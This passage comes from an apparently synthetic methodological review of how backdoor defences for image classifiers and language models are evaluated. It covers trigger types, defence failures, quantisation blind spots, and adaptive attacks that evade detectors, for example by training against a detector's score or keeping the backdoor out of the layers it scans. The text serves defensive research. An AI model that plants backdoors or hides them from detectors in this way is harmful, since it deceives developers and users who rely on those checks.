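| BadNets | 2.49 | 6.44 | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 | 6.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Blended | 3.86 | 5.95 | 6 of 8 |
| LF | 3.25 | 5.20 | 5 of 5 |
| BPP | 4.28 | 6.55 | 5 of 5 |

Both rules removed the backdoor equally often, but the realistic rule did more damage to the clean twins, the models that had no backdoor. The damage was greater for seven of the nine attacks and the same for the other two, where both rules gave the same threshold. For three of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for the increase includes zero. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree to within one point on BadNets, but they differed by 3.95 points.

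The difference arises because a clean twin has a very low ASR at every threshold. Which threshold gives the lowest ASR is then a matter of chance, and it is often one where ANP has pruned almost nothing. In effect, measuring ASR with the trigger shows that the model has no backdoor, and ANP leaves it nearly intact. A defender without the trigger has to prune heavily in case there is a backdoor. On victims, ASR usually becomes low only after heavy pruning, so the two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, compared with 35 of 110 on twins.

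Most of the extra accuracy that victims lost under ANP came from using the trigger to choose the threshold, rather than from the backdoor itself. With the threshold chosen by ASR, ANP lowered the accuracy of BadNets victims by 6.50 points, 4.01 more than it lowered that of their twins. If the victims' thresholds stay the same under the realistic rule, as they did in most runs, the difference shrinks to less than a tenth of a point. On WaNet, the repaired twins were 4.95 points more accurate than the repaired victims when ASR chose the threshold, and 0.11 points less accurate under the realistic rule.

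A stricter accuracy budget protects clean models but can leave the backdoor in place. In separate runs with their own code, Xu and colleagues allowed ANP to lose only two points of CA. ANP cleared three of 14 victim models, and the average ASR afterwards was 51%. Those runs also used a different network and a 5% poisoning rate instead of 10%, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason for the failures.

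A defender can add a known trigger to a copy of the model, repair the copy, and see how many epochs or how much pruning it takes to remove that trigger. Those settings may not suit the attacker's trigger, but the defender can choose them without knowing it. Researchers can imitate this by tuning a defence on some attacks, fixing the settings, and reporting ASR on others. The result from the best checkpoint, chosen using the attacker's trigger, is also worth reporting if it is labelled as the best the repair could have done. In the invented example, a paper would then report an ASR of 38.0% for a defender with a two-point budget, and 7.0% for one who knew when to stop.

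## Choosing the triggers, data and models to test on

Most defences look for a property that their designers expect a backdoor to have, such as a small trigger or poisoned examples that the model learns unusually fast. A defence can remove every backdoor with that property but miss all the others. The clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) in a paper therefore depend on which triggers, data sets and networks the researchers chose.

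### How triggers differ and what defences assume

A fixed trigger is the same on every input, like the patch in the digit example. An input-dependent trigger, such as Input-Aware's, differs from one image to the next. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that makes the model assign images of every class to a given class, and an input-dependent trigger has no such pattern to find. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, note that many other detectors also assume a fixed trigger.

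A trigger can also occupy a few pixels or cover the whole input. Neural Cleanse compares the patterns it finds for the different classes and flags a class whose pattern is much smaller than the rest, which suits small patch triggers. The Blended attack spreads its pattern over the whole image, so its true trigger need not be unusually small.

A trigger that is hard for people to see may still be easy to detect from the network's internal features. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, whose slight warping is hard to see but leaves a distinct trace in those features. Adap-Blend uses a visible pattern but produces inconspicuous features. Defences such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training data for examples with unusual internal features, so they should do better against WaNet than against Adap-Blend.

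The labels on poisoned examples affect how the model learns the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the trigger competes with ordinary features that already predict the label. ABL relies on the loss falling fastest on poisoned examples, which is less likely when the labels are correct.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, tested a clean-label trigger that covers the whole image and is hard to see. They poisoned only 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The victim model had a CA of 94.6% and an ASR of 95.7%, while a clean model had an ASR of 5.2% on the same triggered images. These are the results for six defences:

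| Defence | Assumption | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | The model learns poisoned examples faster | CA 91.4%, ASR 97.6% |
| FT-SAM | A few neurons with large weights carry the backdoor | CA 94.5%, ASR 94.8% |
| BTI-DBF | The trigger is separable from the image content | The recovered pattern favoured no class |
| Beatrix | Poisoned images form their own group within the target class | Anomaly score of 1.3, against a threshold of 7.4 |
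| PoisonSpot | Poisoned examples affect training differently from clean ones | Found 5% of poisoned images, flagged 74% of clean ones |
| FREAK | The trigger leaves a strong high-frequency trace | Caught 49% of triggered inputs, flagged 14% of clean ones |

The loss curves confirm the explanation for ABL. The loss on poisoned images was as high as on clean ones or higher, so ABL set aside clean images for unlearning. The other failures have more than one possible cause, because 20 poisoned images are very few for any method that looks for a group. PoisonSpot is designed specifically for clean-label attacks, but it found only about one of the 20.

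Strong blurring, a much simpler defence, cut the same trigger's ASR to almost zero on CIFAR-10, because the trigger alternates from one pixel to the next and blurring averages it away. Weak blurring left ASR at 96%.

Researchers also choose how strong to make the trigger at test time. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that is given the trigger pattern and subtracts it from every input. ASR fell to 50.0% when the test trigger was as strong as the one in training, but was 89.2% when they doubled the test trigger's strength. An attacker who controls the input can make the trigger stronger, so a paper should report ASR at several strengths.

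### What papers test

Abad and colleagues found that defence papers typically test between one and five attacks, most commonly BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. By the survey's dates, the newest of the five most-used attacks is SIG, from 2021, although SIG first appeared in 2019. Most of the popular attacks are dirty-label and have visible triggers. Only 9 of the 183 papers surveyed report any measurement of how well the attack is hidden.

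The choice of data and networks is similarly narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Most papers used three data sets and between one and three types of network, usually including a ResNet. This makes papers easier to compare, but it lets defences become specialised for small images and one family of networks.

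Adding attacks helps little if they share the same properties. For example, three attacks that differ only in which corner holds the patch all test the same assumption. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend choosing attacks, data and networks that differ from one another, rather than just using more of them.

### What changed with the trigger

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two newer attacks. AdvDoor's trigger is a single disturbance computed to fool a network, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. Some of these attacks hardly worked even with no defence. These are the average ASRs on undefended ResNet-18 networks, in percent:

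| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 51.2 | 84.7 |
| WaNet | 56.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| AdvDoor | 5.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 0.1 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-100, an ASR of 45% after a defence would be a large improvement against BadNets but almost none against WaNet. AdvDoor and Narcissus are not useful tests on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, because neither attack produced a working backdoor there. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset that tests the defences against all five attacks.

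On MNIST, results varied little between the BadNets, Blended and WaNet triggers. NAD and PDB (which plants its own harmless backdoor during training) reduced ASR to between 10% and 18% and kept CA above 92%. On CIFAR-100, both defences reduced ASR to 1% or less on the simpler triggers, with a CA of 60% to 70%.

Narcissus was much harder to remove. The two defences with the lowest ASR against it, AIBD and Metasift, reduced CA to below 10%. Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part, did better, with an ASR of about 22% and a CA of about 53%.

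AIBD and Metasift damaged the model whatever the attack, not only under Narcissus. Their average CAs on CIFAR-100 were only 3.6% and 12.6% even when the training data contained no poison. We can therefore learn little about clean-label triggers from their low ASR against Narcissus.

A simple trigger can also defeat a defence that works against harder ones. Incompatibility clustering, which groups training examples and discards those that don't seem to belong, left an ASR of 93.8% on BadNets. Testing only the newest attacks would miss failures like this.

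### What changed with the data, network and poisoning rate

Changing the data set could reverse the result. These are averages over attacks and networks at a poisoning rate of 1%, as CA / ASR in percent:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |
| NAD | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| CBD | 59.9 / 46.0 | 32.7 / 27.8 |
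| Spectral Signatures | 57.9 / 63.5 | 16.0 / 84.6 |
| BadExpert | 82.1 / 73.9 | 76.8 / 57.3 |

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. PDB, one of the best on the smaller data sets, did not finish on ImageNet-1K within the time limit, and the other defences left ASR high, ruined CA or both.

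NAD's CA of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what guessing gives with 1,000 equal classes, so its ASR of 50.0% does not mean that half the attacks succeeded in any ordinary sense. A network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% if it isn't, so the average may be 50.0% because half of the ruined networks gave every image the target label. The average ASR was also 50.0% when the data contained no poison.

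Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varies between data sets. For one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, let $\text{ASR}_i$ be the ASR on data set $i$, $\mu$ the mean over the data sets and $n$ their number. The deviation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{ASR}_i - \mu|,$$

and their score averages this over all combinations. I-BAU had one of the lowest scores, which looks like consistency. But I-BAU ruined CA on ImageNet-1K, so the score partly rewards it for damaging the model. Any measure of consistency needs to include CA as well.

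Results also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, the ASR with Trap and Replace was about 7% on DenseNet-121 but 51% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Part of this gap may come from the attacks. Without a defence, Blended had an average ASR of 49.6% on DenseNet-121 and 99.5% on ViT-B/16, so the defence had a stronger backdoor to remove from the transformer.

The effect of the poisoning rate varied between defences. On CIFAR-100, raising the rate from 0.5% to 20% increased Metasift's average ASR from 8.3% to 68.3% but lowered PDB's from 34.3% to 20.7%. These averages do not cover the same attacks, because Narcissus, a clean-label attack, can't reach the higher rates on CIFAR-100. Its absence could make some defences look better at those rates.

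Abad and colleagues tested only five attacks, all on images, and acknowledge that using default settings probably understates how well several defences work. Their results show that published settings often fail to transfer to other data, but not that the methods would fail after tuning.

### Why language-model defences work on some attacks only

Language models show an even sharper split between dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested four defences on models that sort news articles, rate film reviews or respond to harmful requests. The triggers were a rare word, a natural phrase and a style of writing. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are the average ASRs over the nine combinations of data and trigger, in percent:

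| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
| CRoW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

A paper that tested only dirty-label attacks would rank CRoW first and RepGuard last, and one that tested only clean-label attacks would swap them. Averaging the two columns hides this difference, because the averages for all four defences fall between 53% and 62%.

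The results on harmful requests need some caution because the paper gives two different undefended ASRs for the rare-word, dirty-label attack on this model, 82.4% in one table and 61.2% in another. The split is just as clear on the news articles and film reviews, where the undefended figures differ by less than five points.

To explain the split, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model, each on clean and triggered inputs. For each of the four combinations, let $g$ be the model's score for the target label minus its score for the true label. Write $g_{CC}$ for the clean model on clean inputs, $g_{CT}$ for the clean model on triggered inputs, and $g_{PC}$ and $g_{PT}$ for the poisoned model on the same two kinds of input. The total shift towards the target is then

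$$g_{PT} - g_{CC} = (g_{CT} - g_{CC}) + (g_{PC} - g_{CC}) + I.$$

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger alone, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights alone. The interaction $I$ is the rest of the shift, which appears only when the poisoned model is given an input containing the trigger. For a dirty-label attack that used a phrase as its trigger, the total shift was 18.7, of which the trigger contributed 0.5, the weights almost nothing and the interaction 18.2.

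They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the 60 features that contributed most to the shift. Some were nearly inactive except when the poisoned model received a triggered input. One of these had an average activity of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations of model and input. Mixed features were also active on ordinary inputs and became more active with the trigger.

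In a Gemma model trained on news articles, dirty-label attacks used 27 to 35 nearly silent features and 9 to 13 mixed features, while clean-label attacks used 10 to 16 nearly silent features and 23 to 26 mixed features. BEEAR and CRoW assume that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal functioning, which fits the dirty-label pattern. RepGuard is meant to disentangle the model's internal representations, which fits the clean-label pattern.

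As a test, they forced suspicious features back to the values they have in a clean model. On Llama, this reduced average ASR to about 6% for both kinds of attack, so the backdoors depend on these features. But they reported the result with the lowest ASR among those that kept CA nearly unchanged, and a defender without the trigger couldn't pick it out. The test also doesn't show that the mix of features is why BEEAR fails on clean-label attacks. Showing that would require checking which features remain active after BEEAR has run.

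### Whether removing known triggers removes unknown ones

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger might hope that training the model to ignore a different one will help, as it sometimes did for Bouger and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger made the model switch to French. Removing the trigger for German, or those for upper-case or lower-case text, also disabled the French one.

Two other backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Removing the language, sentiment or letter-case backdoors left the average ASR of these two near 100%. A defender who tested only the other six backdoors would have judged the method much more favourably.

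Bouger and colleagues linked success to how similarly two removals change the model. For each component $\ell$, let $d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in its activity, on inputs containing trigger $b$, after the model learns to ignore $b$. Let $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the change on the same inputs after it learns to ignore another trigger, $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell} |d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)}|.$$

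Backdoor $b$ usually stayed active until this distance fell below a threshold, and then its ASR dropped sharply. Across the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between distance and ASR was 0.93. This correlation includes measurements from every stage of training, so it may partly reflect both numbers falling as removal proceeds. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires inputs with that backdoor's trigger.

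The method also worked on backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German triggers during pre-training, and the researchers added the others later. Removing the later lower-case trigger weakened both language triggers. The researchers suggest that defenders could plant and remove their own backdoors in the hope of removing an attacker's as well.

All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text. The main concern, which Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models may have learned to ignore any such group of words. A stronger test would remove word triggers and then measure ASR on triggers of another form, such as a writing style or an ordinary sentence.

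### Why the worst case belongs beside the average

Averaging over attacks can hide a complete failure. In this invented example, two defences face the same five attacks, all with an ASR near 100% beforehand:

| Attack | ASR after defence A (%) | ASR after defence B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 18 |
| Blended | 1 | 22 |
| WaNet | 2 | 25 |
| Input-Aware | 1 | 20 |
| Narcissus | 97 | 23 |
| Average | 20.4 | 21.6 |
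| Worst case | 97 | 25 |

Defence A has the better average, but it does nothing against Narcissus. An attacker who can choose the trigger would choose Narcissus. Testing A on another five easy attacks, each with an ASR of 1%, would lower its average to 10.7% without making it any safer.

This also happens in published results. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defences against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ESTI had an average ASR of 8.0%, but its ASR was 64.5% on Blended, one of the two most common attacks in the literature, and averaged 1.7% on the other nine. NAD had a worse average, 14.2%, but its ASR on Blended was only 5.5%.

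ESTI's average CA was 81.9%, but against DUBA, an attack that hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image, its CA was only 20.0%, with an ASR of 0.01%. Its worst ASR and worst CA came from different attacks, so an evaluation that reported only one of the two metrics would have missed one of the failures.

A paper should print one row per attack, with CA and ASR before and after the defence and the ASR of a clean model on the same triggered inputs. It can then give the averages, along with the highest ASR and the largest loss of CA, and name the attack that produced each of these two worst cases. The worst cases cover only the attacks tested, and an attacker who designs a trigger for the defence may achieve a higher ASR.

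### When the deployed model is not the tested one

Developers often compress a model before they deploy it, storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. This step, known as quantisation, saves memory and computing time. Pandey and Ye tested whether five detectors could still recognise a model with a BadNets backdoor after compression. Only Neural Cleanse recognised any at full precision. These are its results with a ResNet-18 network:

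| Data | Weights | CA (%) | ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8 | 99.8 | Detected |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8 | 99.8 | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7 | 91.0 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0 | 99.4 | Detected |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0 | 99.4 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6 | 99.3 | Detected |

Compressing the model to 8 bits changed neither CA nor ASR, but it stopped Neural Cleanse from working. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the pattern Neural Cleanse found for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 for all classes. On the 8-bit model, the patterns for all classes had a size of 27.9, so none stood out.

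Pandey and Ye attribute the problem at 8 bits to the gradients that guide the search, which become uninformative when the weights can take only a few values. In the traffic-sign results, however, Neural Cleanse worked with even coarser 4-bit weights, which the researchers simulated using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The problem at 8 bits may therefore come from searching through real 8-bit operations rather than from the lost precision.

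The evidence is thin because the fall in the overall detection rate from 20% to 0% is a loss of only two detections out of ten. Two of the other detectors, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, look for poisoned examples in training data, but the test protocol supplied only clean images. That could explain why they failed even before compression.

Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before compression, which would have caught both of these backdoors but would miss one designed to stay dormant until the model is compressed. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that most existing defences assume the backdoor is already active at full precision. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced one such dormant attack from 2021 and measured an ASR above 90% once the weights were reduced to 8 bits.

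Evaluators therefore need to test both versions. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) suggests compressing a model in several ways and flagging it if its behaviour differs between them, but leaves validating such detectors to future work. After repairing a model, researchers can compress it in the format its users will run and measure CA and ASR again, because a low ASR at full precision doesn't guarantee a low one after compression.

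## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

BadNets and Blended, the two attacks that defence papers test most often, are older than the first backdoor defences, so neither was designed to get past one. An attack success rate (ASR) measured with them shows how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, can give a very different ASR.

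### What the attacker may know

Attackers can differ in what they know about a defence and in what they can do once it has run:

- An attacker who is ignorant of the defence chooses the trigger and the poisoned examples without trying to avoid anything.
- An attacker who knows the type of defence might expect the defender to prune neurons or search for a small trigger, but lacks the details.
- An attacker who has the defence's code can run it on their own models and revise the attack until it works.
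- An attacker who can query the repaired model can send it inputs, observe the answers and adjust the trigger after the repair.

Anyone can query a model behind a public website, even without having the code or knowing which defence its owner used.

It is realistic to assume that the attacker has the defence's code, since Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of defence papers publish theirs. Security engineers also usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. Most backdoor defences have no secret key, so by this principle they should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about them.

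Let $A_0$ be the set of attacks open to an ignorant attacker, $A_1$ the set open to one who knows the type of defence, and $A_2$ the set open to one who has the code. For a defence $D$, the worst ASR at level $k$ is

$$\text{ASR}_k(D) = \max_{a \in A_k} \text{ASR}(D, a).$$

Extra knowledge can't reduce an attacker's options, because the attacker is free to ignore it. So $A_0 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_2$, and therefore

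$$\text{ASR}_0(D) \le \text{ASR}_1(D) \le \text{ASR}_2(D).$$

A defence that holds ASR to 1% against attackers who don't know it could have any ASR from 1% to 100% against an attacker who has its code. Results against ordinary attacks also don't show which of two defences is better, because the one that does best against those attacks may do worst against adaptive ones. Adaptive tests give only a lower bound on the highest ASR an attacker could reach, because researchers try only a few of the possible attacks.

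### What the count of adaptive tests leaves out

About 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider an adaptive attacker. The share is about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

These figures come from a yes-or-no question, so a brief test of one BadNets variant counts the same as a purpose-built attack developed over months. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works. They also write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know the mechanism. That is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure unless they think many of the tests were too weak to count, which they don't say.

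When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. The attack might target a step the defence doesn't depend on. The researchers might have tuned it much less carefully than they tuned the defence, or it might not have worked on an undefended model either. The people running the test usually want the defence to survive, so they have little reason to keep improving an attack that fails.

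### A detector that failed when training settings changed

Some defences fail against attackers who know almost nothing about them. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that inspect a finished model and decide whether it has a backdoor. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. The third, a meta classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights. It was trained and validated on 100 models, half of them backdoored.

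All three detectors did reasonably well on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers. They identified 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly classified 83% to 100% of the clean ones. Benchmark builders normally train the backdoored models with typical settings, which suit a strong backdoor and a short training run, but an attacker may prefer a different trade-off.

Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa while varying how strongly the model learned from the poisoned data, using the usual training intensity, a lighter one and a heavier one. They tested three detectors on two data sets (film reviews and hate speech) with three kinds of trigger, which gave 18 comparisons. Lighter and heavier training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. On the hate-speech data, the accuracy of one detector, the meta classifier, on backdoored models fell from 100% to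 0%.

The detectors failed for different reasons. Heavier training moved the weights well outside the range of the models the meta classifier was trained on. It also removed most of the gradient information that DBS uses to search for the trigger. After lighter training, a search could still approach the true trigger, but the trigger fitted the target label much less closely, so a detector was less likely to recognise it as a trigger. PICCOLO was more vulnerable to the lighter training, while the other two detectors were more vulnerable to the heavier training.

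The 12 out of 18 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the film-review backdoors even at the usual intensity, so its accuracy there could hardly fall further. However, the comparison scored the detectors only on backdoored models. A detector that flags every model would score 100%, so the meta classifier's starting figure alone doesn't show how well it separated backdoored models from clean ones. The study also covers only one fairly small language model and only backdoors that cause misclassification.

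Yan and colleagues suggest training meta classifiers on models with a range of intensities. This should help at those intensities, but an evaluation would then need to use others that the detector's designers had not seen. Clean accuracy and attack success rate can't show whether the detector misses backdoors at these new intensities, because both measure only the backdoored model.

### Two papers that attacked their own defences

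Two defence papers from 2026 report adaptive tests with opposite results. The decoy-shortcuts paper by Zhu and colleagues proposes Trapping and Removing (TR), which adds a small side branch to the network before training. This branch tends to learn the backdoor faster than the main network, and the defender discards the branch after training.

Their adaptive attacker has the clean data and knows the network design, but can't interfere with training after releasing the poisoned data. They built three attacks, each aimed at a property that TR relies on. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent:

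| Property the attack targets | CA before TR | ASR before TR | CA with TR | ASR with TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples are learned quickly | 88.2 | 99.99 | 94.5 | 0.00 |
| The side branch learns the backdoor | 81.0 | 99.8 | 94.2 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned and clean images have different features | 75.6 | 80.8 | 90.0 | 1.90 |

TR appears to stop all three attacks and raise CA by 6 to 14 points, but that rise is a reason for caution. In the same paper, ordinary backdoored networks with no defence average 94.5% CA for the type used in the first two rows and 89.8% for the type in the third. The CA figures before TR are well below these averages. Those figures probably come from the model that the attacker trained briefly to compute the triggers, while the figures with TR come from a new model trained in full.

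The paper attributes the low ASRs to the triggers transferring poorly from one model to another. If so, they might also have failed on a new model trained without TR. The missing control is to train an ordinary network in full on the same poisoned images and measure its ASR. An ASR near 100% would show that TR stopped the attack, and one near zero would show that the attack never worked on new models.

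Another experiment in the paper suggests that TR might be weaker against WaNet's image warping, which is harder for the side branch to capture than a patch. WaNet's ASR was 1.3% with the standard branch but above 80% with a branch one block smaller or larger. The three adaptive attacks all used faint added patterns rather than warping, and the paper leaves optimised attacks with more complex triggers to future work.

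Khilar reports two attackers who defeat the paper's method, which tries to identify a language model's trigger from its weights alone. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from those of the suspect model, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary, and compares the result with what clean fine-tuning produces. It then outputs the single token that stands out most.

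The token that the method named was part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, and in 12 of 14 when the attacker left the earliest layers untouched. Two other attackers defeated the method. One kept the backdoor out of all the layers that the method reads, and the method named the trigger in 0 of 16 models. The other trained the model to keep the method's score for the trigger low, and recovery fell from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2 at every strength tested.

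Khilar also measured how evasion affected ASR and CA. Training against the score left ASR at 1.00 and CA at 0.88, the same as without it. Keeping the backdoor out of the scanned layers destroyed it in four of eight models in one version of the attack and in none of eight in another. Those four models are not successes for the attacker, whether or not the detector flags them. An adaptive test of a detector therefore needs ASR and CA as well as the detection rate.

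In all eight models trained against the score, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network. It lost its top rank only when the method combined the results from each place into one answer. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause on clean models. Another fix, rescaling the scores from each place, reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

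TR's better result doesn't show that it is the stronger defence, because the two methods do different jobs and TR's attackers may have been weaker. Khilar's evidence is also limited. It comes from models of half a billion parameters or fewer, and the test of training against the score used two triggers with a single run each.

### What makes such a test credible

An adaptive attack should first succeed against an undefended model trained in the same way. It should then target what the defence depends on. Evaluators should report how many versions of the attack they tried and how much computing time they used, ideally as much as for tuning the defence. Results at several attack strengths also help, because a defence that works at one strength may fail at another.

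The order of work also matters. Khilar wrote down the method before creating the test triggers, and recorded before each experiment what every possible outcome would mean. That makes it harder to adjust the method until it passes. But Khilar chose which layers to read with one of the attacks already in mind, and acknowledges that the method's success against that attack is not independent evidence. Khilar says that testing the final method against attackers built afterwards would provide such evidence, but has not run that test.

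Attacks by other research groups would be better still, because those groups benefit from finding a weakness. Until another group has tried to break the defence, the most useful thing a paper can provide is an attack that beats its own defence, or a clear account of how hard its authors looked for one.

### Whether a low ASR means the backdoor is gone

A repair can also suppress a backdoor without removing it, which ASR doesn't show. In the simplified model of a repair given earlier, ASR reached zero while the trigger kept almost a third of its original effect. If a repair removes a backdoor, the model should be no easier to backdoor again than one that never had it.

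Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took repaired models with a low ASR and briefly retrained them on a small set of images, a few of which were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. Planting the backdoor had taken thousands of poisoned images.

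ASR recovered by about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST (a repair that resets the model's last layer and fine-tunes it) on average across their settings. These are the ASRs for one of the settings, a ResNet-18 network with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The averages cover four attacks:

| Model | Average before retraining | BadNets after | Blended after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
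| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 83.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Before retraining, all six rows look equally safe. CA doesn't separate them after retraining either. For example, ANP's CA on BadNets was 93.75% before retraining and 93.76% after.

The test needs a never-backdoored model as a control. If the control learned the backdoor equally fast, the test would show only that neural networks learn quickly. Min and colleagues therefore used only five poisoned images, because ten with the BadNets patch would have raised the control's ASR substantially.

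For a test with $n$ poisoned examples, the quantity of interest is therefore the excess over a clean model,

$$E(n) = \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}(n) - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(n).$$

Using the averages above, $E$ is 81.2 points for ANP and 91.2 for FST. $E$ must shrink as $n$ grows, since any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data. Measuring $E$ at several values of $n$ would show how much advantage the attacker keeps after the repair.

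The second row of the table is another control, in which the researchers repaired the victim by training it on images with the true trigger and correct labels. A real defender could do this only if they knew the trigger. ASR stayed low after retraining, so a model that once had a backdoor need not relearn it quickly. But the repair also trained the model to ignore that particular trigger, which could make it resist retraining even if traces of the backdoor remain. Passing the relearning test is therefore weaker evidence that a backdoor was removed than failing it is that the backdoor was only suppressed.

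The effect was large but not universal. On ResNet-50, a bigger network, I-BAU's ASR after retraining was 17.9% for BadNets and 98.5% for Blended.

### Why repaired models relearn so quickly

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. If $W_0$ is the victim's weights and $W_1$ the repaired model's, then

$$W(t) = (1-t)W_0 + tW_1$$

describes a straight path from the victim ($t=0$) to the repaired model ($t=1$). They measured ASR along this path. For most repairs, ASR had risen above 20% by the time the weights were a little over halfway back to the victim's. For the repair that used the true trigger, it stayed at 2% or less there and rose only when the mixture was more than 80% victim.

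They concluded that ordinary repairs stop as soon as ASR is low, when the model is still close to the backdoored one. Their own method, PAM, is meant to move it further away. PAM reconstructs a likely trigger and computes each training step from a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is more active. Training therefore has to make the model resist the trigger at that point as well.

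PAM kept the attack success rate low after retraining, but lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the PAM paper used one value of the method's main setting for two of the attacks and another value for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match the setting to it in this way. The paper recommends choosing the value by its effect on clean accuracy instead.

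### The objection that the attacker has unusual access

An attacker who can retrain the repaired model can change its weights, and so could also plant a new backdoor or replace the model. It may therefore seem irrelevant that the old backdoor returns easily.

Retraining a repaired model measures what the repair left behind, whether or not anyone would attack the model in this way. It also reflects a practical risk, because people often fine-tune a repaired model for a new task, sometimes on data they haven't checked. An attacker who can slip five poisoned images into that data, but not fifty, benefits if the backdoor was only suppressed. This risk doesn't arise if the model's owner will never retrain it.

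Min and colleagues also offer a version of the attack that adds a small disturbance to each triggered image instead of changing the repaired model's weights. Across five repairs on CIFAR-10, this raised ASR by an average of 66.1 points. They describe the attack as needing only queries, but they computed the disturbances using a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. When disturbances computed for one repair were used against models repaired by other methods, the average ASR was 32.1%, which is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

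The clean control is also less independent here. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a term that penalised success on a stand-in for a clean model. That term partly explains the low ASR on clean models.

### Measuring traces inside the model

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, by Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), looks for the backdoor in the model's internal activity. It identifies the neurons in the victim model that respond most to the trigger, then compares their activity on triggered images in the victim, the repaired model and a clean model. The comparison uses a standard similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activity match.

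For layer $l$, let $S_D^{(l)}$ be the similarity between the repaired model and the victim, and $S_C^{(l)}$ the similarity between the clean model and the victim. With $N$ layers, the backdoor existence coefficient is

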